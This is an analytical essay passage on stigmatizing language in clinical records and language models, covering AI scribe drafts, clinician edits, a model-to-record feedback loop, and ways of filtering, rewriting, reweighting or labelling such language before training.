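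Huang and colleagues conclude that models inherit the biases in human-written clinical notes. If so, cleaner training records might make a model less sensitive to loaded wording. The argument has five premises, and the evidence for them varies:

1. Clinicians use stigmatizing language in records. Many studies have found it, though estimates of how often vary widely.
2. In those records, stigmatizing language goes together with less care. The experiments on human readers make this plausible, but they used fictional patients and can't show what real records contain.
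3. The models trained on such records. This is unknown for most general models.
4. That training taught the models to connect the language with less care. Huang's team did not train any models, so its experiment has no evidence on this.
5. Models recommend less care after reading stigmatizing notes. The experiment supports this, although some of the facts changed too.

Someone who accepts that models react to stigmatizing notes can still reject the conclusion, because the reaction could have another source.

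One possible source is ordinary English, where "claims" suggests doubt in a news report or an argument between neighbors. A model could learn this without seeing a single hospital note. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested a similar distinction using everyday sentences. Models estimated how likely a statement was before and after they received new information, introduced either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the hearsay version moved the estimate 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. The study did not test "claims" or medical decisions, but it shows that models discount reported information about everyday matters too.

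The ordinary-English explanation works well for wording that expresses doubt and fairly well for wording that assigns blame, because "failed to" implies criticism in any setting. It works less well for medical shorthand such as "poor historian", whose meaning a model would probably have to learn from medical text.

Models may also be sensitive to style in general. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote medical cases in a more emotional or uncertain tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. After the rewrites, the accuracy of the five models tested fell by 1.3 to 14.2 percentage points, while physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points. This comparison favors the physicians because it uses only cases where their majority recommendation had stayed the same. The models also tended to recommend more unnecessary care after the rewrites, whereas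 Huang's stigmatizing notes led to less care. General instability might explain why models change their answers, but not why they consistently recommend less treatment after reading stigmatizing notes.

### When a model should take a doctor's doubt into account

A model may also be right to treat a doctor's doubt as evidence, because the doctor has met the patient. How much weight the doubt deserves depends on how often doctors are right when they express it.

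Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients who report not drinking are telling the truth, and that doctors write that the patient "claims" not to drink for 60% of those who are still drinking and 20% of those who are not. Doctors would use the word for 12 of the 20 drinkers and 16 of the 80 truthful patients. Of these 28 patients, 16 (57%) are telling the truth. A model that reads "claims" should therefore lower its estimate that the patient is telling the truth from 80% to 57%.

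Suppose that doctors are quicker to doubt one group, and write "claims" about 40% of its truthful patients instead of 20%. The word would apply to 32 truthful patients and 12 drinkers, so 73% of the patients described this way would be telling the truth. A model that used 57% for everyone would underestimate how often these patients tell the truth, even if it had learned that figure correctly from other patients. If doctors used the word at the same rate for drinkers and truthful patients, it would carry no information and the estimate should stay at 80%.

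These rates are invented. The studies of doubt in clinical notes don't provide real ones because they lack an independent record of what patients did, so it is unclear how much a model should discount a statement introduced with "claims".

Treating a doctor's remark as evidence makes less sense when the remark is irrelevant to the decision, such as a note about a girlfriend's shoes on the bed when the decision is how to treat a man's pain. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, maligning language lowered treatment scores nearly as much as language expressing doubt, which counts against the idea that models respond only to a doctor's evidence. But the maligning category also included frequent emergency visits and opioid dependence, which may be relevant to treatment, so using only irrelevant details would be a better test.

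### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether a model's reaction to stigmatizing wording comes from records by further training two copies of the same open model, one on real notes and the other on the same notes with pairs such as "claims" and "reports", or "refused" and "declined", randomly swapped. Each word would remain as common as before but would no longer be associated with particular patients or treatments.

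The researchers would then give both copies and the original model the same wording swaps. Some would be medical, and others would involve cases such as a tenant who "claims" or "reports" that the heating has failed. To find out whether a reaction is reasonable, the researchers could add a fact that settles whether the person's statement is true. If the cirrhosis notes included regular negative alcohol tests over the full 18 months, "claims" would add almost no information about whether the patient had been drinking.

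| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The copy trained on real notes reacts more than the copy trained on exchanged words | The model learned some of the reaction from the notes |
| Both copies and the original react alike, including to the tenant | Ordinary English is enough to explain the reaction |
| The reaction to "claims" disappears when the tests settle the question | The model treated the doctor's doubt as evidence |
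| The reaction remains despite the tests | The model responds to the attitude, whatever the facts |

A model might discount a patient's pain because it has learned from records that doctors' doubts are often justified and applies that lesson too broadly, though other explanations are possible. No test can establish how much pain someone is in, but researchers could check this explanation by attributing the doubt to a clerk who never met the patient. If the model discounted the pain just as much, it would not be treating the doubt as a clinician's expert judgment.

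The original model may already have trained on some clinical notes, so a null result would show only that adding more made no difference. Researchers could avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on text they had checked for clinical notes, though these models would be weaker than the ones doctors use.

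## Models that write new records

AI scribes write the first draft of many clinical notes. When a clinician signs a draft, it becomes part of the patient's record, and a developer who later trains a model on that record will use the text as an example of how clinicians write. If models use more or less stigmatizing language in their drafts than clinicians would, the difference could grow with each generation of models. Researchers have studied several steps of this process, but not the whole cycle.

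### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe transcribes the recorded visit, and a language model then writes a draft note from the transcript. UC Irvine Health, a health system in California, tried two commercial scribes in its outpatient clinics between late 2023 and mid-2025. Clinicians could use up to four sections of each draft: the history of the illness, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan, which gives the clinician's opinion and the next steps. They could edit each section before signing the note.

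A loaded word can enter a note when the patient or clinician says it aloud, when the model generates it, or when the clinician types it while editing. The signed text looks the same in each case, so a developer who has only the signed notes can't tell which words came from a model.

Mistakes can enter the same way. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* cites a study of simulated visits whose transcripts averaged 13.9 errors each. About a fifth of those errors reached the note, or between two and three per visit.

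Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at UC Irvine Health for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some had seen AI drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's or included a conversation with a nurse about another patient's chemotherapy. One said a draft presented the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it". Such sentences are neutral in tone but false. Clinicians reported these mix-ups when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room, so the drafts may be less accurate for disabled people who bring someone to speak or interpret for them, though the interviews don't show whether they are.

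### What clinicians change in the drafts

The main evidence on stigmatizing language in scribe drafts also comes from UC Irvine Health. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* compared 66,297 draft sections with the versions that clinicians signed, using a lexicon of 251 terms. Clinicians added listed terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every listed term from 2,371 others. The researchers conclude that editing can add more stigmatizing language than it removes.

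| | AI drafts | Signed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with a listed term | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Listed terms in total | 19,877 | 23,116 |
| "Control" and "believes" | 10,375 | 9,655 |
| "States" | 360 | 1,674 |
| "Apparently" | 38 at most | 1,148 |
| "Refused" | 38 at most | 167 |

That conclusion depends on the lexicon, and many of its matches are probably harmless. "Control" and "believes" account for 52% of the matches in the drafts. A clinician may write "control" about blood pressure or contraception, and "believes she hurt her back on Tuesday" doesn't necessarily express doubt. The list also includes "failure", as in heart failure, and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease.

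Two other words, "states" and "apparently", account for about three quarters of the net rise in listed terms after editing. Scroggins and colleagues count "states" as preferred wording, so by their standard many of these edits would be improvements. "Apparently" is more likely to convey suspicion. "Apparently stopped drinking in May" suggests disbelief, but "apparently had a scan at another hospital" may mean only that the clinician hasn't seen the report.

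Only 2% of the clinicians' 7,253 additions were terms that more clearly blame or doubt the patient: "refused" (109 times), "unreliable" (13), "adamant" (12) and "poor historian" (11). Even "refused" may be accurate. The study therefore shows that clinicians added more listed words than they removed, but not that they made the notes more demeaning. Someone would have to read a random sample of the edits to find that out.

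A more reliable finding is that most of the wording in a draft survives. When a draft section contained a listed term, the signed version also contained one 83% of the time. A scribe's choice of words can therefore have a lasting effect on the record, even if this list counts the wrong words.

The study can't show whether scribes make notes better or worse overall, because it doesn't compare them with notes the same clinicians wrote without a scribe. Such a comparison would have to account for length, because Li, Zhou and Blackley found that histories written with a scribe were longer and used more complex vocabulary. The Irvine researchers also left out 32,034 sections, about a third of the total, because the signed version was empty. They did not break down the results by patients' sex or race, and they report nothing about disability.

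### Why clinicians add these words

Clinicians may have had some ordinary reasons for the additions. In interviews, they told Guo and colleagues that drafts often turned a tentative opinion into a definite one. One had said "possibly this" to a patient, and the tool wrote it "as if it's definitive". Clinicians put the uncertainty back with phrases such as "low suspicion for lupus", partly for accuracy and partly to protect themselves legally. A clinician who adds "apparently" may also be restoring uncertainty.

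Clinicians also prefer professional phrasing. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* that AI drafts often use everyday language. One clinician in the interviews wanted the conventional "patient denies melena" where the tool had written about black stool.

A psychiatric clinician found the drafts lacking because the work involves interpreting what patients mean as well as what they say. Such interpretation is a legitimate part of psychiatry, but it could also let a prejudiced clinician's disbelief back into a draft that had reported the patient's words fairly. The interviews were about editing in general, not stigmatizing language, so they can't show how often this happens.

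### Stigmatizing language in models' reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can contain stigmatizing language even if the answer does not. Yang, Gu and colleagues tested 107 models on 35 tasks using real clinical text, and posted a preprint on medRxiv in August 2026. They searched the models' reasoning for judgmental or stereotyping terms with a program that a psychiatrist had validated. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarizes the results.

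| Models compared | Rate of stigmatizing language |
|---|---|
| Open-source | 1.97% |
| Proprietary | 1.60% |
| Reasoning | 2.35% |
| Non-reasoning | 1.70% |
| Medical | 1.80% |
| General-purpose | 2.00% |

Medical and general-purpose models did not differ significantly in their use of stigmatizing language. If training on clinical text strongly encouraged this language, medical models should use it more. But medical training data may not include patients' notes, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that models learn the language from records.

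Reasoning models may have a higher rate simply because they write more. They are designed to produce longer chains of intermediate steps, and each extra sentence is another chance to use a listed term. Comparing rates per thousand words would help show whether length explains the difference.

Yesil Science also reports that 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task contained stigmatizing terms. This is compatible with the low rates in the table. If 2% of answers contain such a term, a set of 100 independent answers has about an 87% chance of containing at least one.

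The models' rate was higher than the rate in the source notes in 19.76% of the combinations, and no higher in the rest. Yesil Science describes this as models multiplying human flaws. Some of these increases could be chance, since rates this low fluctuate a lot in small samples. The figure is a reason to check particular models and tasks, but it doesn't show that models generally raise the rate.

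Stigma rates correlated with accuracy at −0.304, so combinations with more stigmatizing language tended to be less accurate. Yesil Science concludes that a model reasons worse when it uses such language. A simpler explanation is that weaker models both make more mistakes and use more stigmatizing language. The tasks are probably the 35 English ones in *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from an overlapping team on which larger models generally scored higher. Difficult tasks might also involve more notes about addiction or psychiatric illness. To test the causal claim, researchers could have the same model solve the same tasks with and without the loaded words in its reasoning.

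Instructions in the prompt reduced the stigma rate by up to 91.91%, though typically by less, without making the models less accurate. This suggests that models often use stigmatizing language when the task doesn't require it.

A model's reasoning doesn't normally go into a patient's record. It can still matter if a clinician reads it or pastes part of it into a note, or if a developer trains another model on it.

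### Terms for addiction

The rates are much higher when people ask models directly about addiction. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a test of 14 models on 60 prompts about alcohol and drug problems and alcohol-related liver disease. Physicians judged that 35.4% of the answers contained stigmatizing language. With instructions to avoid it, the share fell to 6.3%, a reduction of 82%. (The hospital system's figure of 88% matches the fall in the odds.)

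The physicians followed strict guidelines from two American research institutes, which discourage "alcoholism" and "habit" as well as insults such as "junkie". The hospital system points out that the institutes' own names still contain outdated terms. The 35.4% therefore includes words that many people with these conditions use about themselves, and it isn't comparable with the roughly 2% in the reasoning study. Longer answers were more likely to contain such language, which fits the explanation that reasoning models have higher rates because they write more.

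*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) reports a test in which models used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" especially often when the prompt contained them. This matters for AI scribes because their input is a conversation. If a patient says "I'm an addict", the draft note may call him an addict, turning his description of himself into the clinician's description of him. De Vries and Schaub also cite work by Hackl in which models often used person-first language for depression and anxiety, but did so less reliably for addiction and sometimes introduced labels the user hadn't used.

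Newer models won't necessarily avoid stigmatizing language. Kennedy argues that developers may have other priorities, and that the randomness in models' output makes it hard to guarantee what any one draft will contain. Clinicians would still have to check each note, perhaps while seeing more patients.

### Mental illness

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, looked for prejudice that does not show in a model's final answer. The researchers, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, gave eight models short descriptions of people with conditions such as depression, schizophrenia or an eating disorder. They then asked the models questions from surveys of public attitudes, such as how willing the respondent would be to have the person marry into the family.

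One model was "probably willing" to accept a woman with depression, but part of its reasoning was that her condition is treatable, which implies that someone with a chronic illness would be less welcome. Another model rejected an evening with a man who hears voices because of "potential risks", although the quoted part of his description mentions no violence. Sankar and colleagues report that the models' reasoning contained substantially more stigma than their answers alone.

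The size of the difference depends on what counts as stigma. The researchers had language models mark possible examples, and two clinical experts scored 100 of them for severity. Only 49 remained after the team removed those with little or no stigma and those that appeared only when the model played a therapist. The researchers' main measure still included statements with "low stigma", some of which are debatable. For instance, calling depression treatable may be meant as reassurance.

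None of the 49 examples presented mental illness as a moral failing or as hopeless. This differs from clinical notes, where blame is one of the main kinds of stigmatizing language. The difference may be due to the questions, which were about social contact rather than a patient who had missed treatment. Of this work on model output, the study comes closest to covering disability, but it includes only psychiatric conditions. It found no effect of the person's race or gender.

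### A simple feedback loop

A short calculation shows how drafts could change the records that future models learn from. Suppose clinicians use stigmatizing language in a share *h* of the notes they write themselves. Models draft a share *a* of all notes, and they use the language *k* times as often as it appeared in their training data. If the rate in the training data is *r*, the rate in the next round of notes is:

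next rate = (1 − *a*)*h* + *akr*

The first part comes from clinicians and the second from models. The rate stops changing when the next rate equals *r*, which happens at:

long-run rate = (1 − *a*)*h* / (1 − *ak*)

Take *h* = 20% and *a* = 0.5, so that models draft half of the notes. If models exaggerate slightly, with *k* = 1.2, the rate rises from 20% to 22% in the first round, then to 23.2% and 23.9%, and eventually settles at 25%. If they tone the language down, with *k* = 0.8, it settles at about 17%. The notes that clinicians write themselves keep pulling the rate back toward 20%, so this pull weakens as models draft more:

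| Share drafted by models | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 20% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 20% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 13.6% | 20% | 37.5% |

The formula works only if *ak* is below 1. If models drafted 90% of notes with *k* = 1.2, *ak* would be 1.08 and the rate would keep rising, but *k* would have to fall at some point because the rate can't exceed 100%.

The loop could also create a difference between groups. Suppose clinicians use stigmatizing language in 20% of their notes about women and 20% of their notes about men, but the models' *k* is 1.2 for women and 1 for men. If models draft half of the notes, the long-run rates would be 25% for women and 20% for men. A similar difference could arise between disabled and non-disabled people.

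Real training would differ from this in several ways. For example, developers also train on older notes, which makes the change slower and smaller. If half of each model's training text were old notes with a rate of 20%, the case with *k* = 1.2 would settle at about 23% instead of 25%.

Clinicians also edit drafts. In the Irvine data, 83% of the sections that had a listed term still had one after editing, and 7.8% of the sections without one gained one. Including these figures in the calculation changes the long-run rates to about 25% for *k* = 1.2 and 20% for *k* = 0.8. Editing would cancel nearly all the benefit of a model that tones the language down. These percentages also count harmless words, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

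Finally, *h* may not stay constant, because clinicians may change how they write after reading a model's drafts. De Vries and Schaub describe experiments by Mittal and colleagues in which stigmatizing AI-generated text made readers more punitive toward people with opioid use disorder, and destigmatizing text made them more compassionate.

### How large *k* might be

None of these studies measures *k*. Measuring it would require knowing how often stigmatizing language appears in a model's training notes and how often the model uses it in drafts about similar patients. The drafts would also have to come from conversations in which nobody uses stigmatizing language, so that the model couldn't simply copy it. The study of 107 models compared each model's output with the note in its prompt, not with its training notes.

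*k* could be above or below 1, because a low temperature, which favors likely words, would make stigmatizing wording rarer where it is uncommon and more frequent where it is already the norm. Suppose a model has learned to write "noncompliant" in 20% of the places where it could write that or a neutral phrase. At a temperature of 0.5, it would write "noncompliant" only about 6% of the time, so *k* would be about 0.3. But if clinicians use the word for some group 60% of the time, the model would use it about 69% of the time at the same temperature, and *k* would be about 1.15.

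Models do exaggerate some other patterns. OLMo's excess of women among its invented sarcoidosis patients is comparable to a *k* of about 1.5. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with 36,000 clinical vignettes and found that they often misrepresented patients' race and gender compared with real disease rates. But exaggerating demographic differences in who gets an illness doesn't necessarily mean a model will also exaggerate how rudely clinicians write about the patients.

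Instructions may matter more than any of this. A prompt that cut stigmatizing language by 80%, roughly the reduction in the addiction study, would lower a model's *k* from 1 to 0.2. If models drafted half of the notes, the long-run rate would then fall from 20% to about 11%, and nearly all of the remaining stigmatizing language would come from notes that clinicians write themselves. An AI scribe's maker could probably achieve some of this reduction without retraining the model, though the addiction study tested answers to questions, not drafts of notes.

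### Whether a loop already exists

No published example shows every step of the loop. AI drafts are entering records, but the models known to have trained on hospital notes learned mostly from older text. MIMIC-III predates AI scribes, and the notes used for Lang1 end in 2023, the year the Irvine pilot began. Makers of commercial scribes may train on more recent notes, but little is public about what they use.

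Stigmatizing language could also return to the record through a shorter loop that involves no training. Several clinicians in the interviews wanted the scribe to read the patient's existing record to get their history and medicines. The scribe could then also pick up "noncompliant" from a note written years earlier and use it in a new draft, much as happens now when clinicians copy old notes forward. Because the model might rephrase the sentence, a search for copied text could miss it.

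Guo and colleagues also recommend that scribes adapt to each clinician, partly through "controlled learning from prior edits". This would save clinicians from making the same correction every day, and those who remove judgmental words would get drafts with fewer of them. But if a clinician regularly changes "missed two doses" to "noncompliant", the scribe would learn to write "noncompliant" about later patients.

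## Removing, rewriting or labelling the language before training

The simplest way to change records before training a model on them is to delete stigmatizing words or leave out the notes that contain them. Developers can also rewrite the wording, balance it between groups, give it less weight in training, or keep it and label it. Much of the evidence on these options comes from web text, which AI companies often filter for toxic content.

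The case for removal has four premises:

1. The wording adds little useful information to the record.
2. Detectors can find it.
3. A model can't recover the judgment from the text that remains.
4. Losing the text does less harm than removing it does good.

### Removing terms from intensive care notes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, ran the most direct test of removal. They trained a model on MIMIC-III notes on about 33,000 intensive care patients to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They built it from scratch because existing clinical models had often been trained on MIMIC-III and might already have learned from the same language. They then trained it again after deleting 33 listed terms, such as "noncompliant", "refused" and "combative", from the notes.

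When the model used notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care, its F1 score was 2.97 points lower for Black patients than for White patients. Deleting the stigmatizing terms cut this gap to 0.05 points, mostly because the score for Black patients rose. The last column gives the results of deleting the terms only from the notes of well-connected clinicians.

| Notes from the first 24 hours | Original notes | All listed terms deleted | Only well-connected clinicians' terms deleted |
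|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Black patients | 61.14 | 63.73 | 68.71 |
| F1, White patients | 64.11 | 63.78 | 64.04 |
| Accuracy, Black patients | 92.17% | 93.67% | 93.72% |
| Accuracy, White patients | 89.83% | 90.80% | 89.61% |

Accuracy, however, was already higher for Black patients, and deleting all the terms widened that gap from 2.34 to 2.87 points. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because about 90.5% of these notes were about patients who survived, so a model could be right about 90.5% of the time by always predicting survival.

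With notes from the whole stay, deleting the terms raised the overall F1 from 64.7 to 66.4. Going by the published figures, however, the share of deaths the model caught fell from about 46% to about 34%, while false alarms fell from about 13% to 6% of survivors. The model was predicting death less often, and a hospital might get much the same change without deleting any words by raising the score at which the original model gives a warning.

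Liu and colleagues identified well-connected clinicians by linking 1,492 clinicians through the patients they shared. Deleting only the well-connected clinicians' stigmatizing terms gave a slightly higher overall F1 than deleting everyone's, and Liu and colleagues recommend it as the better strategy for fairness. But it left the F1 for Black patients 4.67 points higher than for White patients, a larger gap than the original, which had favored White patients.

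The large jump after restoring some of the terms suggests that scores may vary a lot between training runs. The paper gives no error ranges, and only about 7% of the notes were about Black patients. The team included a useful control when it deleted terms from the test notes alone. In notes that contained listed terms, deleting them raised the share of deaths caught from 57.3% to 58.3%, while deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference. The retraining experiment, which produced the main result, had no such control.

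Another experiment tested whether this language harms Black patients more. Adding "Pt is an African American" to every test note lowered the share of deaths caught from 46.3% to 40.6%, while adding "Pt is a Caucasian" hardly changed it. Also adding a history of drug abuse lowered the share by a further 4.1 points in the notes labelled African American and 4.6 points in those labelled Caucasian, so mentioning drug abuse did not widen the gap.

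The word list is also crude. It includes "adherence", "compliant" and "narcotics", which are often neutral, and "compliance", which in intensive care can describe how easily the lungs expand. It also includes "user", so deleting listed words would turn "wheelchair user" into "wheelchair". Deleting "refused" from "refused intubation" leaves "intubation", which suggests that the patient was intubated.

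It is unclear how many notes the deletion changed. The paper reports 121,765 notes with listed terms (21.5%), but its breakdown of the same collection by note type adds up to only 38,198 (6.7%). Himmelstein's team, whose list Liu's team adapted, flagged 2.5% of admission notes at another hospital.

The notes came from one hospital between 2001 and 2012, and the model was a small classifier that doesn't write text. No one seems to have published this test with a generative model. The study shows that removing the language may change which patients a prediction model gets wrong, but it is weak evidence that doing so makes the model fairer.

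### Information in the words

Liu's team concludes that the listed terms are mostly noise. As a possible explanation, they note that the model gave these terms over six times as much attention (a measure of how heavily it weighs each word) as the average word. But a useful word should also get more attention than average, because notes contain many words like "the" and "with".

In the researchers' main example, the stigmatizing word also has medical meaning. A man fell down some steps at home, lost consciousness and was "very combative" when he came round. The model put his risk of death at 48%, or 60% when the researchers hid "combative". He later died, so the word made the model's estimate less accurate. To a doctor, though, combativeness after such a fall can be a sign of brain injury, so deleting the word would remove useful medical information.

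Stigmatizing language can also predict outcomes because of how staff treat the people they describe. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and reducing stigmatizing language in home healthcare*, cite earlier work in which home visits averaged 46 minutes for patients described this way and 70 minutes for others. If shorter visits lead to worse care, deleting the language could make predictions less accurate. A developer might still delete it so that the model doesn't treat unequal care as a fact about the patient.

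Researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence say that clinicians may find it hard to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence". Deleting "frequent flyer" loses no facts if the record also gives a count of visits, but deleting a loaded word does lose facts when it is the only record of something that happened.

### What detectors leave behind

Suppose 25% of notes contain stigmatizing language, and a detector has 93% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If a developer removes every flagged note, about 2.3% of the remaining notes will still contain the language. Columbia Nursing describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT caught only about half of the stigmatizing language in 140 notes from two urban hospitals. If a detector with the same 97% specificity caught half of the affected notes, about 15% of the remaining notes would still contain the language.

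A detector can also miss more of the language for one group than for another. Suppose clinicians use the language in 20% of notes about each of two groups, and the detector catches 95% of it for one group and 85% for the other. After deletion, the language would remain in 1% and 3% of notes, so a model would train on notes that stigmatize the second group three times as often. Chen and colleagues found similar gaps between age groups. A developer who checked only the overall rate would miss the problem, because that rate would still have fallen a great deal.

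### What a model can still infer

Removing a loaded word doesn't always remove the judgment. The home healthcare researchers quote a nurse's note that a patient "claims smoking cessation, but ashtray still noted on nightstand". Changing "claims" to "reports" leaves the "but" and the ashtray, so a reader or a model can still detect the nurse's doubt. Keeping that doubt may be right if the ashtray is relevant evidence and doesn't belong to someone else in the home.

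Models can also infer patients' race from redacted notes, as Adam and colleagues showed. Clinicians' decisions remain in the record too. If doctors gave less pain relief to patients they disbelieved, a model can learn from the doses that such patients get less, even if no note contains the word "claims". The third premise is therefore the weakest of the four. Deleting stigmatizing language can make a model less likely to write "claims" without changing the treatments it recommends.

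### The cost of losing text

Leaving out whole records removes the most data, and it affects some groups more than others. If a developer using records from New York's public hospitals dropped every patient with a stigmatizing term in their notes, the data would lose about a sixth of the patients who had experienced homelessness, but only 3% of all patients. Disabled people with long medical records would probably also be dropped more often than average.

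Filters for web text have had similar side effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. A common list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two classifiers removed mentions of Western women three to four times as often as mentions of Western men, though neither removed more than 1% of any group's mentions. Differences by origin were less consistent, and the study did not cover disability.

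The filters removed mentions of Western women partly because of subject matter, as the most common occupation among these women was pornographic actor. Removing that text may be reasonable, but it leaves less text about women in the collection. Filters can also mistake African American English for offensive language and remove text by minorities as a result.

The choice of filter also matters. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged as harmful, another flagged only 35.8%. Filters for "quality" removed far more text but were bad at finding toxicity. One removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged.

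Deleting stigmatizing phrases should do less damage to a model's useful abilities than deleting whole notes. When Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from general models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. A hospital wants to keep the medical knowledge, so it has good reason to delete as little of each note as possible.

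Filtering may also be less effective at removing attitudes than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training. Other studies found that filtering out toxic text did not give lasting protection against toxic output. Stigmatizing language is more like toxicity, because a model can also learn it from ordinary text.

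### Rewriting notes in neutral language

Rewriting keeps more of the record, but the rewriter can lose facts or add false ones. *What Seems to be the Problem?* (Gourabathina, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, describes MedStiLE, a program that edits notes using grammar rules. It looks for 70 keywords, and changes "the patient claims she has pain in her elbow" to "she has pain in her elbow" and "refuses" to "does not want". It also deletes any sentence that contains a listed adjective such as "cranky" or "dramatic".

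These rules turn patients' accounts into statements of fact. In the thesis's example, "She claims God will cure her" becomes "God will cure her". The same rule would change "claims to have stopped drinking" to "has stopped drinking", which may be false. The program also treats "reports", "states" and "says" as stigmatizing, so it turns neutrally worded accounts into statements of fact too.

Deleting sentences can be even more harmful. The listed adjectives include "confused" and "delirious", so the program would delete a sentence reporting that an older patient became delirious overnight, which is a medical emergency. A model trained on the edited notes would have fewer examples of delirium to learn from.

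Twenty students rated the edited sentences as less stigmatizing than a different set of unedited ones, but they did not check whether the edits were accurate. The thesis describes the average ratings as standardized scores, but they are too far apart for that, so only the direction of the result is usable.

Language models write better sentences. In the ChatGPT study described by Columbia Nursing, the rewrites scored 2.7 to 3.0 out of 3 for being respectful while preserving medical accuracy. But a high average can hide a few serious errors. *Beyond GPT-4* discusses a study in which GPT-4 rewrote British guidelines on injectable medicines to make them easier to read. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 20% of 153 subsections, an addition in 5% and a change of meaning in 12%. The pharmacists often disagreed, and 65% of the problems were each flagged by only one pharmacist. Newer models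 probably make fewer mistakes, and clinical notes differ from guidelines. Still, if a model changed the meaning of notes at even a tenth of that 12% rate, it would alter about 12,000 notes in a million, and no clinician would read most of them before training.

The instructions given to a rewriting model can also cause it to remove useful information. Huang and colleagues, who tested rewriting at the time of use, told their models to treat social and economic details as maligning if the details were unnecessary and not clinically relevant. A disabled patient may miss an appointment because of a broken lift or the lack of a bus. A model that classed this reason as irrelevant would delete it but leave the missed appointment in the record.

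### Swapped copies and lower weights

Developers can also balance the language between groups. For each note about a woman, they can add a copy that describes a man, and vice versa. If the groups are the same size and clinicians write "claims" in 55% of notes about one sex and 45% of notes about the other, the rate becomes 50% for both. The training data then no longer links the word with one sex, but the model will write "claims" just as often overall.

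Swapping also removes real differences. Some notes, such as those about pregnancy, make no sense after a swap, and a model trained on the rest would learn that every other condition is equally common in women and men. Swapping race would change few notes, because most don't mention it. Disability is even harder to swap, because changing "uses a wheelchair" to "walks" changes the medical facts and may contradict the rest of the note.

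Lower weights leave the text as it is but reduce its effect on training. The developer multiplies the penalty by a weight *w* whenever the next word is a loaded one. If clinicians write "claims" in a share *q* of cases and "reports" in the rest, the probability of "claims" that gives the lowest average penalty is:

probability = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

| Weight on "claims" | First group | Second group | Odds ratio |
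|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 8% | 1.49 |

Giving a stigmatizing word such as "claims" a lower weight in training makes it rarer for everyone but leaves the odds ratio between the groups unchanged. Adding copies of the records with the patient's group swapped makes the language fairer without reducing the amount of it. A developer could combine the two methods. Even at a weight of zero, the model still receives "claims" as context for the words that follow, so it can learn how doctors treat patients described this way.

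Weights can also correct for copied text, and this doesn't require a detector. If the same sentence appears in five notes about a patient, giving each copy a fifth of the normal weight makes it count once.

A more selective method would estimate which passages cause the unwanted output. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this for toxic language with influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training text contributes to a model's behavior. In principle, this could identify notes that contain no listed stigmatizing words but still lead a model to blame patients.

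### Keeping the language and labeling it

Keeping the language may also be useful. A model used in a hospital will receive notes that contain "noncompliant", and it may more reliably recognize the word as a judgment if it has trained on examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on web text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small models, with one billion parameters each, on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They measured the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100, using two sets of prompts.

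| Training | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| Clean text, then weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| 10% toxic text | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| 10% toxic text, then weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Text labeled with toxicity scores | 22.0 | 28.3 |
| Text labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic" | 19.0 | 30.1 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes. Without steering, the model trained on some toxic text was more toxic than the one trained on clean text, but with weak steering it was less toxic. Li and colleagues suggest that the toxic examples helped the model represent toxicity separately from other ideas, making it easier to suppress without harming the rest of the output. The benefit of steering shrank when more than 10% of the training text was toxic.

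The finding is evidence against assuming that the cleanest training data always gives the best model, especially if developers train or steer the model further afterward. It may not apply to hospital notes, because the models were small and 4chan posts are much more obviously abusive than phrases like "poor historian". ToxiGen includes text about people with physical and mental disabilities, but the results don't show how the models handled that text.

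The last two rows of the table show results for labels. During training, each text came with a toxicity score or a sentence labelling it toxic or non-toxic. After training, the researchers put the non-toxic label in the prompt, which roughly halved toxicity on the first collection of prompts but hardly changed it on the second.

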